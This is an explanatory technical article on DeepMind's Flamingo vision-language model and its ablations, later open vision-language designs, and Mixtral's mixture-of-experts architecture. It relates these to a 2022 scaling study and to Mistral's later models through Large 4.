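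On the other nine tasks, prompting alone did not beat the best earlier systems. On VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, Flamingo scored 67.6% with 32 examples in the prompt, while the best earlier system scored 81.3%. After fine-tuning, Flamingo scored 82.0% on VQAv2 and set records on five of the nine tasks. Its scores with "zero" examples came from prompts that contained two sample answers without their images.

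### What mattered in the design

The team retrained the 3-billion-parameter version with one change at a time to find out which parts of the design were responsible for its performance. To get the overall score, they expressed the model's result on each of five tasks as a percentage of the best published result, then averaged the percentages. The model was given four examples in the prompt. COCO tests image captioning and VATEX tests video captioning, and both are scored by similarity to human captions. OK-VQA consists of questions about pictures that require outside knowledge.

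| Version of the 3B model | Overall | COCO | OK-VQA | VATEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 70.7 | 86.5 | 42.1 | 53.4 |
| No interleaved web pages | 53.4 | 54.1 | 36.5 | 23.5 |
| No image-caption pairs | 60.9 | 66.3 | 39.2 | 41.6 |
| No video-caption pairs | 67.3 | 84.2 | 43.0 | 46.0 |
| No gate | 66.5 | 78.4 | 40.5 | 47.5 |
| Simple feed-forward network instead of the Resampler | 66.6 | 78.6 | 42.2 | 44.7 |
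| New block at every fourth layer, not every layer | 68.8 | 82.3 | 42.7 | 50.8 |
| Language model trained too | 62.7 | 81.2 | 33.7 | 53.9 |
| Language model trained from scratch | 57.8 | 74.8 | 31.5 | 50.1 |

The training data mattered more than any single component. Removing the web pages lowered the score by 17 points, mostly in captioning, while removing the gate lowered it by about four and made training unstable.

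Training the language model along with the new parts made the results worse. The team attributed this to "catastrophic forgetting", in which new training overwrites what a model learned before. The scores fit that explanation, since they fell sharply on OK-VQA, which depends on stored knowledge, but not on video captioning. Mixing Chinchilla's original training text back in did not work as well as freezing the language model.

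The team did not repeat its runs to measure random variation, so small differences in the table mean little. For example, the version with a new block at every second layer scored 68.2, slightly below the version with one at every fourth layer.

### Limits, bias and toxicity

Flamingo sometimes gave answers that were plausible from the text but wrong for the picture, or guessed when the picture didn't contain the answer. Alayrac and colleagues suspected that these errors came partly from the language model. Flamingo was worse than contrastive models at classification, and its performance levelled off beyond about 32 examples. It could not directly produce outputs such as the outline of an object.

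To test for bias, the team compared the quality of captions for COCO photographs of women and men, and of people with darker and lighter skin. None of the four differences was statistically significant. The largest, measured with no examples in the prompt, was 0.091 in favour of darker skin, on an average score of 0.843. A real gap of that size would matter, so the test was probably too small to rule out a meaningful difference, and the team cautioned that a larger sample might reveal one. Perspective API, the classifier used on Gopher, flagged some captions as toxic, but the team read them and found nothing clearly wrong. All of those captions were for ordinary photographs, and the team did not run the same check on offensive images.

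The team removed sexually explicit material from the training data but left other toxic content in, citing the reasoning in the Gopher report. They warned in the model's documentation against using Flamingo in any application without further safety work for that application. DeepMind kept the model for its own researchers.

### Mensch's part

The paper has 27 authors. Five of them, including Jean-Baptiste Alayrac and Karen Simonyan, share the main credit. Mensch is in a second group of eight who contributed equally, listed alphabetically from Iain Barr to Eliza Rutherford. This suggests a substantial role more strongly than his place on the Gopher report does, but his task on Flamingo is not public, and neither the first nor the final version of the paper describes each author's work. He was also the third author of the Chinchilla paper, so he may have worked on the language-model side, but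 this is a guess.

### What became of the design

Because DeepMind released neither Flamingo nor its data, other researchers built their own versions. In *OpenFlamingo*, Gao, Awadalla and colleagues (2023) trained five models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using Flamingo's architecture with public language models and data. Across seven tests, these averaged 80% to 89% of the corresponding Flamingo models' scores. On VQAv2, the 9-billion-parameter version scored 52.7% with no examples, compared with 51.8% for the original, but 53.3% with 32 examples, compared with 60.4%. Gao and colleagues suspected the cause was their web data, in which most sequences had few images. That would fit DeepMind's own tests, which showed the importance of training on pages that mix images and text. Another group, led by Hugo Laurençon, trained open models of this type with 9 and 80 billion parameters.

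Laurençon's group later compared cross-attention with a more direct design, which converts the visual tokens to the format of word vectors and puts them straight into the language model's input. Both designs used Mistral 7B as the language model. In *What matters when building vision-language models?* (2024), the group found that cross-attention was clearly better as long as the image encoder and language model stayed frozen. When the researchers also trained small additions to the encoder and language model, the direct design gained 12.9 points and cross-attention only 0.6, which put the direct design ahead. The direct design also had fewer parameters, 8.3 billion against 10 billion according to *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024). In a smaller captioning experiment in *Efficient Architectures for High Resolution Vision-Language Models* (2025), cross-attention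 again did better with a frozen language model.

DeepMind's choice was sound for a model that had to stay frozen, but the reason for freezing weakened once there were gentler ways to train a language model further. The 2024 comparison does not fully settle the matter, because it had no text-only tests, and protecting Chinchilla's language skills was one of the original reasons for freezing it. Some later models kept the Resampler. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) lists it as the connector in Idefics2, which Laurençon's group built after its comparison, while LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL use a two-layer network.

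Mistral's Pixtral uses neither Flamingo's cross-attention nor its Resampler. *Pixtral 12B* (2024) describes how the company trained a new image encoder with 400 million parameters and connected it through a two-layer network to its existing language model, Mistral Nemo, which handles image tokens exactly like text tokens. Pixtral cuts an image into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes 4,096 tokens, twice as many as Flamingo used for 32 images. Flamingo first shrank every image to 320 by 320 pixels, which loses small print. Pixtral can handle so many tokens because its context window holds about 131,000, 64 times the length of Chinchilla's training sequences. It scored 78.6% on VQAv2 with less than a sixth of Flamingo's parameters, although the two models were tested under different conditions. Mistral trained Pixtral on documents with interleaved text and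 images, as DeepMind had trained Flamingo, but this was common practice by 2024.

Mistral's later models appear to follow Pixtral. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, Mistral AI's documentation for a model from December 2025, lists a language model and a separate image encoder with 2.5 billion parameters, but does not explain how they connect. The evidence is better for Mistral Small 4, from March 2026. vLLM's guide to running it, *Mistral Small 4 119B 2603*, mentions a "Pixtral-style encoder" and a projector, which converts image vectors for the language model. In *Introducing Mistral Large 4*, from October 2026, Mistral AI described its newest large model as "natively multimodal" and promised details of the architecture later.

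## From the 2022 paper to Mixtral 8x7B and Mistral's later models

Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B in December 2023, about seven months after the company was founded. It is a mixture-of-experts model based on the company's first model, the dense Mistral 7B. Anyone may download it and use it commercially. If the 2022 scaling study influenced any of Mistral's models, it was most likely Mixtral, because Mensch and Diego de las Casas, two of the study's four first authors, also co-wrote the Mixtral paper.

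### The layer and its size

Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe a Transformer with 32 layers, each with eight experts in place of the usual feed-forward block. The router multiplies a token's vector $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives one score $s_i$ per expert. It keeps the two highest scores and converts them into weights that add up to 1. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what those two experts produce:

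$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top 2}} g_i\, f_i(x) \qquad \text{with} \quad g_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top 2}} e^{s_j}}$$

If the two highest scores are 2 and 1, for example, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27. The router chooses one of 28 possible pairs of experts for every token in every layer.

The published dimensions are enough to work out the model's size. Its vectors have 4,096 numbers, and each expert expands them to 14,336 and back. The experts are of a type called SwiGLU, which has three matrices instead of the usual two, so one expert has $3 \times 4{,}096 \times 14{,}336$, or about 176 million, parameters. A set of one expert from each of the 32 layers has 5.64 billion. The rest of the model has about 1.6 billion: 1.34 billion in the attention parts and 0.26 billion in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. The routers add only about a million. This gives

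$$\text{total} = 8 \times 5.64 + 1.6 \approx 46.7 \text{ billion} \qquad \text{active} = 2 \times 5.64 + 1.6 \approx 12.9 \text{ billion}$$

These figures match the 47 billion and 13 billion parameters that Jiang and colleagues report. The model has fewer than the 56 billion parameters that the name "8x7B" suggests because only the experts exist in eight versions. One set of experts plus the shared parts has 7.2 billion parameters, the same as Mistral 7B.

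At two bytes per parameter, Mixtral takes up about 93 gigabytes, even though it needs only about as much computation per token as a dense 13-billion-parameter model. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of active parameters doesn't reflect memory use and that routing adds overhead. They consider such models better suited to processing many requests at once.

### What Mixtral took from the 2022 paper

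Apart from two shared authors, the papers have few documented links. The Mixtral paper lists its 26 authors alphabetically by first name, without describing their individual contributions. Jiang and colleagues cite the 2022 study once, alongside two other papers, as an example of alternative ways to build a router. For the router they used, they cite a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google. The closest overall design they name is GShard, a 2020 Google system that routes only every other feed-forward block and has a more elaborate rule for the second expert. They do not use the 2022 study's scaling law or effective parameter count.

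Both papers distinguish active from total parameters. Anyone who builds a mixture of experts has to do this, so the similarity is weak evidence that the 2022 paper influenced Mixtral.

The design departs from most of the 2022 advice:

| Design choice | 2022 study | Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per routed layer | 64 or 128 advised | 8 |
| Experts per token ($K$) | 1 advised | 2 |
| Feed-forward blocks routed | half to all advised | all |
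| Active parameters | up to 1.3 billion in the main experiments | 13 billion |
| Router | Sinkhorn-BASE advised | softmax over the two highest scores |
| Balancing the load | part of the routing step | not described |

Using two experts per token was common at Google. Shazeer's group had conjectured that a router needs at least two experts to learn properly, and Clark and colleagues mention GShard and GLaM as models that used two. Google's Switch Transformer had since shown that one could be enough. A single expert would not work with Mixtral's formula, however, because the softmax of one score is always 1, so the weight would give the router no training signal. Sinkhorn-BASE avoids this by computing probabilities over all the experts before it picks one.

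Jiang and colleagues warn that an uneven load can overwhelm individual chips but do not say how they balanced the load during training. They mention Megablocks, software that lets experts process different numbers of tokens efficiently, without the fixed limit per expert used in the 2022 experiments.

### Applying the 2022 law

Mixtral has 13 billion active parameters and eight experts, which gives it an effective parameter count of about 18 billion under the Sinkhorn-BASE coefficients. Clark and colleagues published the coefficient $c$ to only three decimal places, and because of this rounding alone, the effective count could be anywhere from 16 to 20 billion.

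This extrapolation is rough because Mixtral has a different router and ten times as many active parameters as the largest model in the main 2022 experiments. The coefficients also hold only for training on 130 billion tokens, which would be ten per active parameter for Mixtral. Jiang and colleagues do not say how many tokens Mixtral was trained on, but if it was many more than 130 billion, the later scaling studies suggest that 18 billion is too low.

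Mixtral differs from the 2022 design in using two experts per token and routing in every layer. These differences probably matter less, because the general form of the law depends only on computation per token and total size. Mixtral stores 3.6 times as many parameters as it uses on each token. A model of the 2022 design with 1.3 billion active parameters and eight experts would store 3.2 times as many as it uses, so the two differences nearly cancel out.

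The same calculation suggests why Mistral may have ignored the advice to use 64 experts. With that many, Mixtral would have had $64 \times 5.64 + 1.6 \approx 362$ billion parameters. At two bytes each, they would fill at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory, compared with two for the real model. Under the law, the effective parameter count would be about 27 billion (22 to 33 billion, allowing for the rounding of $c$). Mistral would have needed nearly eight times the memory for one and a half times the effective parameter count.

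That would have been a poor tradeoff for a company that wanted other people to run its model. Mistral contributed changes to vLLM, a free program for running language models, so that people could run Mixtral entirely on open-source software. Limited memory is a plausible reason for choosing eight experts, and is consistent with the 2025 finding that the best number of experts falls when memory is scarce. But this is an inference, since Jiang and colleagues do not explain the choice.

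### The match with Llama 2 70B

Mistral's main claim for Mixtral was that it matched or beat Llama 2 70B, a dense model from Meta, with about a fifth of the active parameters. Jiang and colleagues ran both companies' models through their own tests:

| Model | Active parameters | MMLU | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HumanEval (code) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 13B | 55.6% | 16.7% | 64.0% | 18.9% | 6.0% |
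| Llama 2 70B | 70B | 69.9% | 25.4% | 73.0% | 29.3% | 13.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 7B | 62.5% | 23.2% | 62.5% | 26.2% | 12.7% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13B | 70.6% | 30.6% | 71.5% | 40.2% | 28.4% |

Mixtral was level with the Meta model on MMLU, far ahead on code and mathematics, and slightly behind on TriviaQA and some common-sense tests. Its lead was larger in European languages other than English. On a French version of MMLU, it scored 70.9%, compared with 64.3% for the Meta model.

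Taken at face value, these scores would imply an effective parameter count of around 70 billion, about four times what the law predicts. But the dense Mistral 7B, which has no experts, also beat Meta's Llama 2 13B by seven points on MMLU with about half the parameters. Part of Mixtral's result must therefore come from something other than its experts, probably Mistral's training data.

Comparing Mixtral with Mistral 7B removes some of this advantage but still doesn't isolate the effect of routing. Mixtral's MMLU score is eight points higher and its MATH score more than twice as high, but it also uses nearly twice as many parameters per token, and Mistral trained it on data with a much larger share of multilingual text. Jiang and colleagues don't report results for a dense model with 13 or 18 billion parameters trained on the same data for the same time, which would settle the matter.

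Natural Questions is one of the two closed-book tests that Mensch worked on for Gopher. Gopher answered 24.5% of the questions correctly with five examples in the prompt. Mixtral reached 30.6% with a sixth of Gopher's stored parameters and less than a twentieth of its active ones, though the two teams may have scored answers differently.

Mistral also fine-tuned a version of Mixtral for conversation. In late December 2023, it had a rating of 1,121 on a public leaderboard where people choose between anonymous answers, just ahead of the best version of GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1,117. No model with downloadable weights ranked higher.

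### What the experts learned

Jiang and colleagues found no clear pattern by subject in Mixtral's use of its experts, such as one handling biology and another philosophy. They ran the model on different parts of The Pile and counted how often the first, sixteenth and last layers used each expert. Biology abstracts, philosophy papers and scientific papers written in LaTeX went to the experts in very similar proportions. Only a set of computer-generated mathematics problems differed slightly.

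Syntax had more effect on which expert a token went to. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, and so did the spaces that indent lines of code, especially in the first and last layers. The 2022 study's fixed hash assigns experts by the token's identity alone, so in every layer it would send all occurrences of a token to the same expert.

Neighbouring tokens also tended to share an expert. In the sixteenth layer, 24% to 28% of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before them, about twice the 12.5% expected by chance. In the first layer, the figure was about 14%. When many tokens in a row use the same expert, they can overload the chip that holds it, but a computer with little memory can save time by keeping recently used experts loaded.

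Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning*, measured how much each of the model's 256 experts contributes to accuracy, which counting how often the model uses an expert does not show. They disabled many different combinations of experts and calculated each expert's Shapley value, the average difference it makes to accuracy across these combinations. The tasks were arithmetic with large numbers, identifying the language of a sentence, and naming the capitals of 20 countries.

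One expert in the second layer was crucial to all three tasks (arithmetic, languages and capitals). Disabling it reduced average accuracy, originally 87.8%, by 16%, while disabling the other seven in that layer made little difference. The same experts tended to matter for every task in the first six layers, but different experts mattered for each task in later layers.

Dixit and colleagues then tested the model on school mathematics problems with some experts disabled. Its accuracy with all experts active was about 65%. Disabling the 70 experts that had contributed least to arithmetic, more than a quarter of the total, reduced accuracy by only 14%. Disabling a single important expert reduced it by about as much, and with the 40 most important disabled, the model solved no problems.

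The later layers can be specialised without contradicting Mistral's finding, because an expert may receive the same share of tokens from every subject and still matter more for some of them. The three tasks also contain very different text, with digits in one and foreign words in another, so some of the apparent specialisation by subject could be specialisation by type of token.

### Dense models, then many more experts

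Mistral repeated the design in April 2024 with Mixtral 8x22B, which had eight experts and used two per token. Mistral's next large model, Mistral Large 2, was dense, as were the smaller Mistral Nemo and Mistral Small 3. Large 2 stored fewer parameters than Mixtral 8x22B but used about three times as many for each token. The company returned to mixtures of experts for its largest models in December 2025, with Mistral Large 3.

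| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | Experts per routed layer | Experts per token | Total ÷ active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 47B | 13B | 8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 141B | 39B | 8 | 2 | 3.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 123B | 123B | dense | – | 1 |
| Mistral Small 3 | January 2025 | 24B | 24B | dense | – | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | December 2025 | 675B | 41B | 128 | 4, plus 1 shared | 16 |
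| Mistral Small 4 | March 2026 | 119B | 6.5B | 128 | 4, plus 1 shared | 18 |
| Mistral Large 4 | October 2026 | 1,050B | 49B | 128 (reported) | 4, plus 1 shared (reported) | 21 |

A shared expert processes every token, regardless of routing. The parameter totals for Large 3 come from Mistral AI, and its expert counts come from a specification sheet by ApX. The two sources are consistent. Based on the sheet's dimensions, each expert has about 88 million parameters, half as many as a Mixtral expert, and 128 experts in each of 61 layers would have 688 billion, within 2% of Mistral's total. For Small 4, both the totals and the expert counts come from vLLM.

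Mensch announced another model in June 2026, while a joke about a gigantic, fictional Mistral model was spreading online. Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« On s’est retrouvés sous les projecteurs »* that Mensch had promised, in a series of posts, a new open-weight model that summer, with early access in July. This may have been Mistral Large 4, although its public preview did not begin until 6 October and its weights were not released until 29 October.

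Mistral AI's documentation page *Mistral Large 4* lists 49 billion active parameters for the model and 1.05 trillion in total. KIberblick's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) puts the active figure at 52 billion with the embeddings and output layer included. Mistral's page calls the mixture of experts "granular" but does not give the number of experts. Maier's *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026) gives the figure as 4 out of 128, plus a shared one.

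With 128 experts, the newer models are closer to the 2022 advice than Mixtral was. The ratio of total to active parameters shows this better than the number of experts, because it accounts for differences in $K$ and expert size. A model of the 2022 design with 1.3 billion active parameters and the recommended 64 experts would have about 21 times as many total parameters as active ones, the same ratio as Large 4.

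Large 3 has a more immediate precedent in DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released a year earlier. Both models have 61 layers, vectors of 7,168 numbers and one shared expert. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 other experts, each half the size of those in Large 3, and uses eight of them per token. Red Hat (2025), which helped prepare Large 3 for release, describes it as having "fewer but larger experts", which is how it differs from DeepSeek's model. Red Hat also lists softmax routing for Large 3, as in Mixtral, rather than the Sinkhorn method that the 2022 paper recommended.

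These later designs are also harder to connect to Mensch himself. Guillaume Lample is Mistral's chief scientist, and his team has grown from three researchers to about 300, according to Franzen's *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (2026).
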